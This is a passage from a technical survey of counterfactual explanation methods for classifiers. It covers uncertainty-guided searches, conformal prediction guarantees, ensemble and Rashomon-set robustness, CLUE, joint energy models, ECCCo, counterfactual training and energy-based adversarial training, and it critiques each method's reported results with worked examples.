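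The prototype method may be better than these figures suggest. Its inventors had reported a score on the breast-cancer data that was not significantly different from the ensemble method's, but Schut and colleagues could not reproduce that score. Schut and colleagues also made the digit task easier for every method by choosing targets from a list of suitable classes for each digit, which leaves out difficult changes such as turning a 6 into a 2.

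The search makes the right kind of change to images. To turn a 0 into a 3, it adds a stroke in the middle and removes part of the left side. To turn a dress into trousers, it adds a split. But the strokes are rougher than real handwriting because the search changes single pixels, and Schut and colleagues concede that it does not capture style.

Schut and colleagues ran two further experiments on where the realism comes from. In the first, on MNIST, IM1 improved as the ensemble grew to about ten members and then levelled off. Adversarial training also improved IM1 but made the changes larger. In the second, they compared entropy on breast-cancer records with entropy on random numbers in the same format. Entropy from a single ordinary network did not distinguish the two, while entropy from 50 networks with adversarial training separated them clearly. That comparison changes both the number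 of networks and the type of training, so it can't show which matters more. Random numbers are also an easier test than nearly realistic records that the classifier gets wrong.

### What happens with an ordinary network

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used the same search to try to turn a 9 into a 7 on an MNIST network with more than 90% accuracy and no special training. The network gave the resulting image a very high probability of being a 7, but the image looked like an adversarial example. Wachter's method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. Only a third method, whose search uses a separate generative model, produced a plausible 7, and Altmeyer and colleagues point out that its realism may come from the generative model.

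The example shows how little the search contributes by itself. Proposition 1 also holds for the plain network, and that network's 7 should have very low entropy. But a single network gives no other predictions to compare with its own, so the epistemic part of its entropy is zero for every input and nothing stands in for $p(x')$. The example therefore does not refute Schut and colleagues, whose method presupposes a classifier with sound uncertainty estimates, as Altmeyer and colleagues themselves note.

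The results in *Clarity* (Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) are harder to dismiss, because the classifiers did have adversarial training and the search used Schut's objective, which averages over an ensemble. The MNIST counterfactuals were still very noisy, and the search did not always reach the target class. Theobald and colleagues conclude that the method suits tabular data better than images. They judged the images by eye and were proposing a competing method, but Schut and colleagues had also observed rough strokes and failures.

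Theobald and colleagues blame the shape of the confidence function. Confidence rises steeply in the region without data between two classes, then levels off near 1. Once the search reaches this plateau, the gradient does little to guide it towards more typical members of the class. Their method trains the ensemble on compressed images. An encoder reduces each digit to 16 numbers, the classifiers learn from those, and a decoder turns the final 16 numbers back into an image. The counterfactuals were cleaner, but accuracy was 98% rather than 99%. The method can't be used to explain an existing classifier that takes images as input, and some of the counterfactuals' realism comes from the decoder that produces them.

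### Lowering the two uncertainties in turn

Raising the target class's confidence lowers both kinds of uncertainty in the end, but it gives no control over the route. Sokol and colleagues therefore penalise them separately. Let $E(x')$ and $A(x')$ be the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, each summed over random points in a small ball around $x'$. Leaving out some terms that keep the result close to the original, the search climbs

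$$\begin{cases}\log p(y'\mid x')-\lambda_1 e^{E(x')} & \text{while } p(y'\mid x')<0.5\\[4pt] \log p(y'\mid x')-\lambda_1 e^{E(x')}-\lambda_2 e^{A(x')} & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the penalties. Using a ball favours points in the middle of a well-supported region over points at its edge. The exponentials prevent the logarithm from dominating the gradient early on, when the target probability is tiny.

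The table of entropies suggests why the order matters. With two classes, any path to the target has to pass through an averaged confidence of 0.5, where the total entropy peaks at 0.693. The path can cross either where the members agree that the classes overlap or where they contradict each other. Penalising epistemic uncertainty from the start favours crossing where they agree. An aleatoric penalty at this stage would push the search away from such a crossing, so it makes sense to add it only later.

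Sokol and colleagues tested two versions on nine tabular datasets, using ensembles of 20 networks. The version that used only uncertainty reached the target class more reliably than four older methods, and its counterfactuals were less ambiguous. But it scored poorly on plausibility, which low epistemic uncertainty should provide. They attribute this to the plausibility measure, which depends on distances between data points. The second version, which also penalised distance from the original, scored much better on plausibility but lost some of the advantage in reaching the target class.

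Sokol and colleagues got a more favourable result in a separate test, where explicitly requiring low epistemic uncertainty produced more plausible counterfactuals than simply maximising the target's confidence. Overall, epistemic uncertainty seems to carry some information about plausibility, but not enough to replace distance.

### Conformal prediction

None of these uncertainty estimates comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction adds one to almost any classifier by testing it on labelled examples it did not train on. It outputs a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set contains the correct label with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%.

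The procedure needs a score $s(x,y)$ for how badly a label $y$ fits the classifier's output. Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *CONFEX*, use

$$s(x,y)=\max_{k\ne y}f_k(x)-f_y(x)$$

which is the best rival logit minus the logit of $y$. It is negative when the classifier prefers $y$. Suppose there are 99 held-out examples. Score each one with its correct label, sort the scores, and call the 90th smallest $q$. For a new input $x$, the set $C(x)$ contains every label whose score is at most $q$.

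If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. With probability 90% it is among the lowest 90, and then the set includes the correct label. In general, for an error rate $\alpha$,

$$\Pr\bigl[y\in C(x)\bigr]\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

The classifier can be of any kind. The only assumption about the data is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new example in with the old ones would not change their joint distribution.

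A counterfactual search can use this by requiring that $C(x')$ contain only the target class. Altmeyer and colleagues add a softer penalty on the size of the set to their method, ECCCo. Bilkhoo and colleagues first tried the strict requirement in a two-dimensional example, where the counterfactual moved a little further past the boundary but ended up in an area with no data.

Under this score, with two classes and $q=0.8$, the set contains only the target when the target's logit exceeds the other by more than 0.8. The conformal condition is therefore just a fixed confidence threshold of about 69%, which the linear classifier in the toy example still passes at $x=5$.

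The guarantee no longer applies at such a point either. It holds on average over inputs drawn the same way as the held-out examples, but the search selects its input instead of drawing it that way. Suppose 95% of loan applicants belong to common groups, for whom the sets contain the correct label 94% of the time, and 5% are unusual applicants, for whom they contain it only 14% of the time. The average is still 90%, but a search could end among the unusual applicants every time.

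### Guarantees for a neighbourhood

A guarantee for every individual input would solve this, but no method can provide one exactly for continuous inputs without assumptions about the data. Bilkhoo and colleagues instead recompute the threshold for each candidate from the held-out examples within a distance $h$ of it, counting the candidate itself as one more example with an infinite score.

This extra score makes the method reject candidates where data are scarce. With $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is infinite when fewer than nine held-out examples lie nearby, because the infinite score then makes up more than 10% of the total. An infinite threshold puts every label in the set, so the candidate fails. At $x=5$ in the toy example there are no neighbours, so the candidate fails despite the linear classifier's 99.995% confidence.

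To find the closest candidate that passes, Bilkhoo and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method that can represent a ReLU network through linear constraints and yes-or-no variables. If a solution exists, the solver finds the nearest one, which a gradient search can't promise. Recomputing the threshold for each candidate is too slow with many held-out examples, so the practical version splits the input space into boxes at most $h$ wide and stores one threshold per box. It rejects candidates that lie too far from the middle of a box's examples. For every box $g$,

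$$\Pr\bigl[y\in C(x)\mid x\in g\bigr]\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

This guarantee applies to random people whose data fall in the box, but the search can still pick an atypical point within it. It also doesn't mean that a single-label set is right 90% of the time. If 80% of the people in a box get both labels, their sets always include the correct one, so half of the remaining single-label sets can be wrong and the coverage is still 90%.

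But the results on tabular data are encouraging. These figures are for a neural network on California housing data with $\alpha=0.1$. Plausibility here compares how isolated a counterfactual is with how isolated its neighbours in the target class are, and higher is better.

| Method | Distance from original | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Closest input in the target class | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.47 |
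| One conformal threshold everywhere | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| One threshold per box | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Schut's search on a single network | 1.71 | −0.98 |

A single conformal threshold was no better than simply crossing the boundary, while local thresholds nearly doubled plausibility. On German credit data, local thresholds scored 1.00 and the single threshold 0.23, though the local thresholds gave counterfactuals further from the originals. Bilkhoo and colleagues report results for the value of $h$ that gave their method the best plausibility, so these figures somewhat overstate its performance. The last row is also not a fair test of Schut and colleagues' method because it leaves out their ensemble.

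The guarantee is hard to test on counterfactuals because an invented applicant has no true label. Bilkhoo and colleagues therefore replaced each counterfactual with the nearest real test example whose prediction set contained only the target class. On these examples, the single threshold fell short of the promised coverage, while local thresholds reached it or came close when the neighbourhoods were small.

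The method does not extend easily to photographs. The authors acknowledge that exact solvers struggle with large networks. Finding neighbours would probably be just as hard, because even a large set of held-out photographs would contain very few within a small pixel distance of any candidate.

### Counterfactuals for many plausible models

An ensemble can also protect a counterfactual against changes to the classifier. If a bank retrains its software, an applicant who has made the suggested changes may find that the new version still refuses her. Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026), in *AVCG*, therefore optimise counterfactuals over a whole distribution of plausible models. Its main term is the expected log-confidence

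$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\bigr]$$

where $\theta$ stands for a model's weights. For an ensemble with equally weighted members, this is the average loss of Schut and colleagues with the sign reversed.

Duell and colleagues try two distributions over models. The first is a Bayesian posterior, which weights models by how well they fit the data and prior assumptions. They approximate it by randomly switching off parts of a network. The second covers a Rashomon set, which contains every model whose validation loss is within a chosen margin of the best. They approximate this set by keeping only the partly switched-off networks that perform well enough. They also train a generator network to produce counterfactuals directly, so they don't need a new search for each input. The generator takes about 0.001 seconds, compared with 0.04 to 0.1 seconds for Schut's search.

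They then trained five new networks per dataset and measured how often these agreed with the target class:

| Dataset | Schut's search: original model | Schut's search: new networks | Duell and colleagues (Bayesian version): new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Spam | 99% | 77% | 100% |

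A counterfactual can be valid for every model used in the search and still fail with a third of new ones. On the breast-cancer data, the counterfactuals from Schut's search were valid for at least 99% of the models in the approximate Rashomon set but for only 66% of the new networks. This suggests that switching off parts of one network, as the approximation does, produces much less variety than retraining.

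This matters for a bound that Duell and colleagues derive. If the models in the set have an average confidence of 0.95 with a variance of 0.002, Chebyshev's inequality gives a probability of at least $1-0.002/0.45^2\approx 0.99$ that a new model's confidence exceeds 0.5. The bound assumes that the new model is a typical member of the set.

The perfect scores also need some caution. The main results do not include distance from the original, and a generator that sent every applicant to the same very typical member of the target class would probably score well on validity and plausibility. On the income data, the plausibility scores of the generated counterfactuals were almost identical across applicants, with a standard deviation of 0.05 compared with 3.2 for Schut's search, as one would expect if the generator had learned to do something like this.

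How a method combines the models also determines whether disagreement counts. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, turns the counterfactual objective into a probability distribution over candidates,

$$p(x')\ \propto\ e^{-\eta\,\ell(x',y')-d(x,x')}$$

whose peak is the ordinary counterfactual (here $\eta$ plays the role of $\lambda$ in Wachter's objective). For several models, Kinjo adds up their distributions. With cross-entropy loss and $\eta=1$, this weights each candidate by the models' average confidence, so two models at 0.99 and 0.01 count the same as two at 0.5. Averaging the losses, as Schut and colleagues do, corresponds to multiplying the confidences and taking a root. That gives 0.10 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Adding distributions keeps candidates that convince only some of the models, which is useful for seeing the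 range of possible counterfactuals but not for finding one that survives retraining.

### Asking what would make the classifier certain

All of these methods start from a decision and a target class. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduces Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), a method that starts from an input the classifier is unsure about and searches for the change that would make the classifier certain. Like Schut's original objective, CLUE's includes an entropy term, but it has no cross-entropy term because there is no target class.

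For the digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, a counterfactual search with the target "9" would close the gap at the top. CLUE could close or widen the gap, since either would remove the classifier's uncertainty, and the part that changes shows what caused that uncertainty. A confidently classified digit needs no change because its predictive entropy is already low.

Searching pixels for low entropy would again turn up adversarial images, which also have low entropy. CLUE therefore searches the compressed codes of a separate generative model for one whose decoded image has low uncertainty and stays close to the original. The decoder is meant to keep the result realistic, so CLUE depends on a generative model, which Schut and colleagues wanted to avoid. Antorán and colleagues report that CLUE outperformed simple baselines, and that people in a user study predicted a model's behaviour better after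 seeing CLUE's explanations.

CLUE returns one change even when several different changes would remove the classifier's uncertainty. *δ-CLUE* (2021) instead searches within a fixed distance of the original's code and returns a varied set, which for the ambiguous digit could include both a clear 4 and a clear 9. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a version that optimises variety directly, and another, GLAM-CLUE, that summarises a model's uncertainty for people auditing it.

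## Counterfactuals from a classifier's own model of its inputs

A classifier can do without the separate generative model that CLUE needs, because its own logits can express how probable an input is as well as which class it belongs to. Define the probability of an input $x$ together with a label $y$ as

$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}=\frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{Z},\qquad E(x,y)=-f_y(x)$$

where $Z$ is the total of $e^{f_y(x)}$ over all inputs and labels. The energy of an input with a given label is simply the negative of that label's logit. Adding up the probabilities over the labels gives $p(x)$ in terms of the energy $E(x)$ defined earlier,

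$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z},\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

so low energy means high probability. Dividing $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives back the softmax confidence. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) points out that this reading requires no change to the network.

A realistic counterfactual $x'$ for the target class $y'$ should have a high $p(x'\mid y')$. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to $p(x',y') = p(y'\mid x')\,p(x')$ for a fixed $y'$. Lowering the energy $E(x',y')$ raises this joint probability, so it accounts for both the class and $p(x')$, which softmax confidence leaves out. This works only if the energies reflect the data distribution.

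### When low energy means a typical input

In the one-dimensional example, the logits were $-x$ for class A and $x$ for class B, with one training point at −1 and one at +1. Now subtract $x^2/2$ from both logits. This leaves the confidences as they were but changes the energies completely:

| Input $x$ | Confidence in B (both versions) | Energy $E(x)$, original logits | Energy $E(x)$, after subtracting $x^2/2$ |
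|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (training point, A) | 0.12 | −1.13 | −0.63 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1 (training point, B) | 0.88 | −1.13 | −0.63 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | −5.00 | 7.50 |

With the original logits, $x=5$ has the lowest energy of the four inputs, as if it were the most typical, but after the subtraction it has by far the highest. The new $p(x)$ is an equal mixture of two bell curves centred on the training points, and $E(x,\text{B})$ is lowest at $x=1$, the training point in B. The high energy at $x=5$ now indicates that the input is off-distribution, even though the classifier's confidence there is 0.99995.

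Cross-entropy depends only on the confidences, so ordinary training doesn't favour either of these two versions, and nothing makes an ordinary classifier's energies follow the data. In *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with TabPFN and TabICL, two networks already pretrained to classify tables. They treated the logits as energies and tried to generate realistic records by moving random ones towards lower energy. This did not produce good records, and generating each record column by column with the same models worked better on every measure.

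### Joint energy models

A joint energy model (JEM) trains the energies along with the classifier. Grathwohl and colleagues, who introduced it in 2019, maximise $\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$ over the training data. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy training. For the second, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights $w$ is

$$\nabla_w\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\bigl[-\log p(x)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\bigl[\nabla_w E(x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat x\sim p}\bigl[\nabla_w E(\hat x)\bigr]$$

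where $\hat x$ is a sample from the model's own distribution. Training thus lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of whatever the model currently considers typical. If the samples become indistinguishable from the data, the two effects cancel.

To draw a sample, the method starts from a random input and repeats

$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x E(x_j)+\epsilon\,r_j$$

where $r_j$ is fresh random noise. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The gradient leads towards low energy, and the noise keeps the samples from all ending up at the same minimum. The samples follow $p(x)$ exactly only in the limit of tiny steps and endless repetition. The original JEM takes about 20 steps per weight update, usually continuing from samples that it has stored from earlier updates.

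These short runs make training unstable because their samples don't really come from the model's distribution, which biases the gradient. The update doesn't raise the energy of low-energy regions that the runs never reach. The network can also keep reducing its loss by making the energies of real data and samples more extreme, because the difference between them has no lower limit. Altmeyer and colleagues add a penalty on squared energies to prevent this.

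Their JEMs were also less accurate than ordinary networks. On MNIST, a single JEM classified 84% of test digits correctly, compared with 95% for an ordinary network, and on pictures of clothing 62% compared with 82%. Averaging five networks narrowed the gaps to 90% against 95% and 78% against 84%. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) adds that JEMs generate worse images than dedicated generative models. (JEM-0's failure to detect attacked off-distribution images concerned its softmax confidence, so it doesn't show how well its energy would have done.)

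### ECCCo, term by term

Altmeyer and colleagues use the energy to search for counterfactuals. Their method is called ECCCo, for Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals, and minimises

$$\ell(x',y')+\lambda_1\,d(x,x')+\lambda_2\,E(x',y')+\lambda_3\,\Omega\bigl(C(x')\bigr)$$

The first term is the loss for missing the target class, such as cross-entropy, which equals $E(x',y')-E(x')$ in terms of energies. Cross-entropy can therefore fall even while $E(x')$ rises and the input becomes less typical, as long as the energies of the rival classes rise more than the target's. The second term is Wachter's distance penalty.

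The third term penalises the energy of the counterfactual with the target label. Altmeyer and colleagues derive it from the JEM training loss, which compares the energy of a real input with that of a sample. During a counterfactual search the weights are fixed and only $x'$ changes, so the sample's energy is constant and they can drop it, which means the search needs no SGLD.

The effect depends on the classifier. With $\lambda_2=0.1$, the value that Altmeyer and colleagues use, and without the distance and fourth terms, the search for B in the one-dimensional example stops at about $x=1.7$ if $x^2/2$ is subtracted from the logits. This is fairly close to the real member at 1. With the original logits, the search never stops, because the energy $-x$ keeps falling as $x$ grows. A strong enough distance penalty would stop it, but not because it had reached typical members of B.

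The fourth term uses the set $C(x')$ of labels that conformal prediction considers possible. A set either contains a label or doesn't, which gives a gradient search nothing to follow, so ECCCo gives each label a degree of membership $C_y$ between 0 and 1:

$$\Omega\bigl(C(x')\bigr)=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{y}C_y(x')-\kappa\Bigr)$$

With $\kappa=1$, a set containing one label costs nothing. Two labels with memberships of 0.9 and 0.7 cost 0.6.

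The search ends when its gradient is close to zero. Altmeyer and colleagues do not stop it as soon as the confidence passes 50%, because that would leave the counterfactual at the decision boundary, where the classes overlap.

### Comparing counterfactuals with the model's own samples

For Altmeyer and colleagues, a counterfactual is faithful if it could have come from $p_w(x\mid y')$, the distribution that the model has learned for the target class. They draw samples $\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_n$ from this distribution with SGLD, using the energy $E(x,y')$, and define

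$$\text{unfaithfulness}(x')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}d(x',\hat x_i)$$

Implausibility is the same average over real members of the target class. Both measures are distances, so lower is better, provided the distance metric suits the data. The experiments on real datasets used ten samples per counterfactual, with 500 steps each.

The measure favours ECCCo somewhat, because ECCCo lowers the same energy that generates the samples. The sampler's settings probably strengthen this bias. The sampler moves by the full gradient at each step, and the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\approx1.4$ for steps of that size. Altmeyer and colleagues follow common practice and use 0.01. With so little noise, the samples should gather near energy minima instead of spreading out according to $p_w(x\mid y')$.

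They tested ECCCo on California housing data with two ensembles of five networks, one of ordinary networks (88% accuracy) and one of JEMs (86%). They compared it with the searches of Wachter and Schut and with REVISE, whose separate generative model produced the plausible 7 in the earlier digit example. ECCCo+ is a version that searches only along the main directions in which the data vary.

| Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | JEM: unfaithfulness | JEM: implausibility |
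|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Schut | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo without energy | 4.03 | 1.12 | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| ECCCo without conformal term | 3.70 | 1.94 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

On the JEM ensemble, ECCCo's counterfactuals are closer than Wachter's to both the model's samples and real data. On the ordinary ensemble, they are closer to the model's samples but much further from real data. The energy term accounts for nearly all of these differences, since removing it brings the results back to Wachter's, while removing the conformal term changes almost nothing.

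### Does plausibility depend on what the model has learned?

Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals "if and only if" the model has learned plausible explanations for the data. If so, an implausible counterfactual would be evidence that the classifier hasn't learned such explanations. REVISE's counterfactuals can't be used this way because they look about equally realistic for both ensembles, with implausibility scores of 0.58 and 0.59.

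Testing the claim without circular reasoning requires knowing what each ensemble has learned without relying on ECCCo's counterfactuals. The table allows a rough check. Unfaithfulness measures a counterfactual's distance from the ensemble's samples, and implausibility measures its distance from real members of the target class. By the triangle inequality, the average distance between the samples and those real members is at least the unfaithfulness minus the implausibility, and at most their sum. This distance is at least 3.4 for the ordinary ensemble, based on the REVISE row, and at most 1.9 for the JEMs, based on the ECCCo+ row. So the JEMs had learned something closer to the real data, and ECCCo's counterfactuals were more plausible for them, as the claim predicts.

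The result for the ordinary ensemble is weaker evidence than it looks. ECCCo reduced unfaithfulness by only 9% compared with Wachter's method, while increasing implausibility by 72%. Its counterfactuals moved away from the real data, to a distance of 1.94, but were still 3.69 from the samples that are supposedly typical for the ensemble, which suggests that the search partly overshot. Altmeyer and colleagues observed such overshooting when they did not regularise the energy enough. A simpler dataset with two separable clusters gives clearer support. On an ordinary network, ECCCo reduced unfaithfulness from 0.46 to 0.17 and raised implausibility from 0.07 to 0.31, whereas on a JEM it lowered both from 0.24 to 0.19.

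Results on another synthetic dataset, in which the classes form concentric circles, go against the claim. A JEM classified the data perfectly, but ECCCo did no better than Wachter's method on either measure, and only 53% of its counterfactuals reached the target class. All of the counterfactuals from Schut's method reached it, with an implausibility of 0.29 compared with 0.69 for ECCCo. Plausible counterfactuals therefore existed for this classifier, but ECCCo didn't find them, and a user who saw only its results might have blamed the classifier for the poor counterfactuals.

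The MNIST digit results are hard to interpret. With a distance based on image structure, all the methods had unfaithfulness scores between 0.243 and 0.250 on two ordinary networks. ECCCo turned a 3 into a recognisable 5 for one of these networks, but its counterfactuals for that network had a higher average implausibility than Wachter's (0.387 against 0.335).

The "only if" half also depends on searching the original features. ECCCo+, which takes its search directions from the data, reduced implausibility on the ordinary ensemble from 1.94 to 1.20 without any change to the classifier. It therefore adds a little realism from outside the model, though less than REVISE does.

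### Training on the classifier's own counterfactuals

If implausible counterfactuals reveal what a classifier has learned wrongly, they can also serve as training examples. In every training round, *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) runs a counterfactual search from some of the training records. A counterfactual is mature once the classifier's confidence in the target class reaches a threshold. Training raises the energy of mature counterfactuals and lowers that of real members of the class. It also uses immature states from the same search as adversarial examples, taking the last state in which no feature has changed by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ and training the network to give it the original label.

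For an original record of class $y$, target class $y'$, real member $x^+$ of the target class, mature counterfactual $x'_m$ and immature counterfactual $x'_i$, the terms added to the ordinary training loss are

$$\lambda_{\text{div}}\bigl[E(x^+,y')-E(x'_m,y')\bigr]+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,L\bigl(e_y,q(x'_i)\bigr)+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\bigl[E(x^+,y')^2+E(x'_m,y')^2\bigr]$$

The first bracket resembles JEM training with counterfactuals in place of SGLD samples. Training this way can be faster because the search often reaches the threshold before the step limit. But counterfactuals are not samples from the model's distribution, so the mathematical reason for expecting $p(x)$ to match the data no longer strictly applies.

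For a linear classifier, the target class has the logit $\theta\cdot x$, so the bracket equals $-\theta\cdot(x^+-x'_m)$. Each training step therefore moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction $x^+-x'_m$, which points from the counterfactual to the real record. For example, if real borrowers with approved loans have less debt than the counterfactual ones, the step makes low debt count more towards approval. When the counterfactuals resemble real members of the class on average, the changes to the weights cancel out.

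The same formula offers a way to make a classifier rely less on features that people can't change. If an applicant's age is treated as fixed, or "protected", the method copies the counterfactual's age into $x^+$ before computing the bracket, so the difference in age is zero and this term never changes the weight on age. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues prove that this makes a linear classifier less sensitive to the protected feature relative to the others. They assume that the features are normally distributed and independent within each class, that each feature has the same variance in every class, and that at least one unprotected feature helps to distinguish the classes.

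They compared the method with ordinary training on nine datasets. The table shows the five that aren't synthetic. "Distance" is the average distance from a counterfactual to real members of the target class, and "mismatch" is the difference between the two groups' distributions. "Cost" is the size of the change needed when the user protects certain features (age in the tabular datasets, and the top and bottom rows of pixels in the digit images). Changes marked with an asterisk were not statistically significant.

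| Data | Distance | Mismatch | Cost | Valid counterfactuals, ordinary → new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | −0.2%* | −34% | −4%* | 99% → 68% |
| California housing | −11% | −63% | −44% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit-card default | −10% | −50% | +18% | 100% → 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% | 100% → 94% |
| MNIST | −6% | +70%* | +35% | 100% → 100% |

The paper's headline reduction in implausibility, up to 90%, comes from the concentric circles dataset. On real data, the counterfactuals moved at most about a tenth closer to the target class, though their distribution as a whole improved more. The scores cover only valid counterfactuals, and on two of the datasets over a quarter of the searches failed after the new training, so some of the improvement could come from excluding difficult cases. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues argue that lower validity is natural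 when training removes easy but implausible ways to reach the target, and that longer searches can raise it.

The theorem doesn't always explain why costs fall. On Give Me Some Credit, protecting age coincided with the largest reduction in cost, yet a separate measure of the network's sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. The network is nonlinear, and the authors suggest that the data may violate the theorem's assumptions or that the measure doesn't suit this dataset.

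When parts of the objective were removed one at a time, the energy bracket accounted for most of the gain in plausibility. The immature counterfactuals improved plausibility further on Adult and MNIST, and using both parts gave the most robust networks. Since the energy bracket alone is close to JEM training, the full objective has a smaller advantage over JEM than over ordinary training.

Of the search methods used during training, ECCCo (without its conformal term) worked best, while REVISE gave smaller improvements and sometimes made plausibility worse. This makes sense, because REVISE's separate model tends to keep the classifier's mistakes out of the counterfactuals, and the classifier can't learn from mistakes that don't appear there.

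### Adversarial training of the energy

RATIO searches for inputs on which the classifier's confidence is wrong, while two recent image methods search for inputs with the wrong energy. Jiang and colleagues measured the gap in $E(x,y)$ between photographs before and after an attack. It averaged 10.2 for an ordinary network, 5.9 for the original JEM and 1.5 for an adversarially trained network. But the energies of generated images and real photographs were closer in JEMs than in adversarially trained networks. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried to bring real, attacked and generated images to the same energy level.

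Their method, EB-JDAT, keeps JEM training and adds a search around each photograph for the point with the highest energy. Training then reduces the gap between that point's energy and the photograph's. The gap fell to 0.9, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against Auto-Attack rose to 68.8%, which they report as 10.8 points above the best adversarial training. The 66% mentioned earlier was against a simpler attack that should be easier to resist, so the two figures presumably come from different settings and may not be directly comparable. The small energy gap also doesn't independently explain the robustness. If $y$ is the correct class, $E(x,y)$ is the negative of the correct logit, and a network whose correct logit hardly moves under attack will naturally keep its decisions.

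The dual adversarial training of Yin and colleagues is closer to RATIO. Like RATIO, it trains on worst-case changes to labelled photographs. It also runs a second search for images and raises their energy, using them in place of JEM's SGLD samples.

An earlier paper on the energy part helps explain how this differs from JEM training. In *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and Rohde train a network to tell real images from attacked ones. With the usual two-class loss, an attacked image with energy $E$ contributes $\log(1+e^{-E})$. Training pushes its energy up with strength $1/(1+e^{E})$, which is 0.5 at $E=0$ but only 0.007 at $E=5$. JEM training pushes equally hard at every energy, so this loss should be less likely to drive energies to extremes. They also found that training learns the data's support, the region where data occur, but not how common each image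 is within it. Such an energy would help steer a counterfactual search away from unrealistic images but do less to steer it toward typical ones.

*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the same work under a new title. Yin and colleagues report stable training on 256 × 256 pixel ImageNet photographs, and image quality that matches or exceeds that of several dedicated generators. They also claim that this combination of image quality and robustness makes faithful counterfactual explanations possible. There is good reason to expect this, because the network produces realistic counterfactuals without a second generative model. But realism and robustness don't measure faithfulness, as Altmeyer and colleagues' comparison with REVISE shows, so the claim needs to be tested separately.

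### One model or two

For tables, d'Hondt and colleagues tested whether a joint model is worth having at all. They compared several kinds on 29 datasets, scoring both classification and the realism of generated records at equal computing cost. One was a JEM without SGLD in training. It alters each real record at random, then alters the result again, to make $M$ copies $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_M$, and minimises the average of

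$$\log\Bigl[\omega+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{E(x)-E(\tilde x_j)}\Bigr]$$

where $\omega$ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable. With one copy and $\omega=1$, the loss is 0.69 if the copy has the same energy as the real record and 0.05 if its energy is higher by 3. The network thus learns to give real records lower energy than altered ones, and it can evaluate all the copies at once.

The energy-based models classified competitively but generated less realistic records than the other kinds. This limits ECCCo, because its counterfactuals can be no more realistic than the energy function that guides its search. The best joint model at the smallest computing budgets was a probabilistic circuit, a network designed to compute $p(x,y)$ exactly. A counterfactual search could use that probability directly and avoid the problems of sampling, but its results would explain the circuit, not another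 classifier.

TabICL came first at larger budgets, but it is a joint model in a looser sense. Its generator combines the classifier with a second pretrained network that predicts numerical columns, so the realism of its records depends partly on what that second network has learned.

A joint model often came close to the best pair of separate models but rarely beat it, so the pair is at least as good a choice for someone who needs both predictions and synthetic records. These scores don't measure explanation quality, though, and explaining a classifier with a separate generator has the same problem as REVISE.

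## Explaining an ordinary classifier with the help of a robust one

RATIO, joint energy models and counterfactual training all produce a new classifier, and their counterfactuals explain that classifier. They reveal little about a network already in use, because the retrained one may reach the same decision for different reasons. Switching to a robust network can also reduce accuracy a lot. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) lists a robust ImageNet classifier with 57.9% accuracy and two ordinary ones with more than 87%. The ordinary ones are also far larger (about 200 and 350 million weights against 25 million), so robustness probably accounts for only part of the gap. Even so, most people would keep the ordinary network and want it explained.

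In 2022, Augustin and colleagues proposed Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations (DVCE) for this case. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and adds two other models to the search. A diffusion model keeps the picture realistic, and a robust classifier guides the search towards features a person can see.

### One denoising step

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, the procedure mixes a photograph $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

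$$z_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

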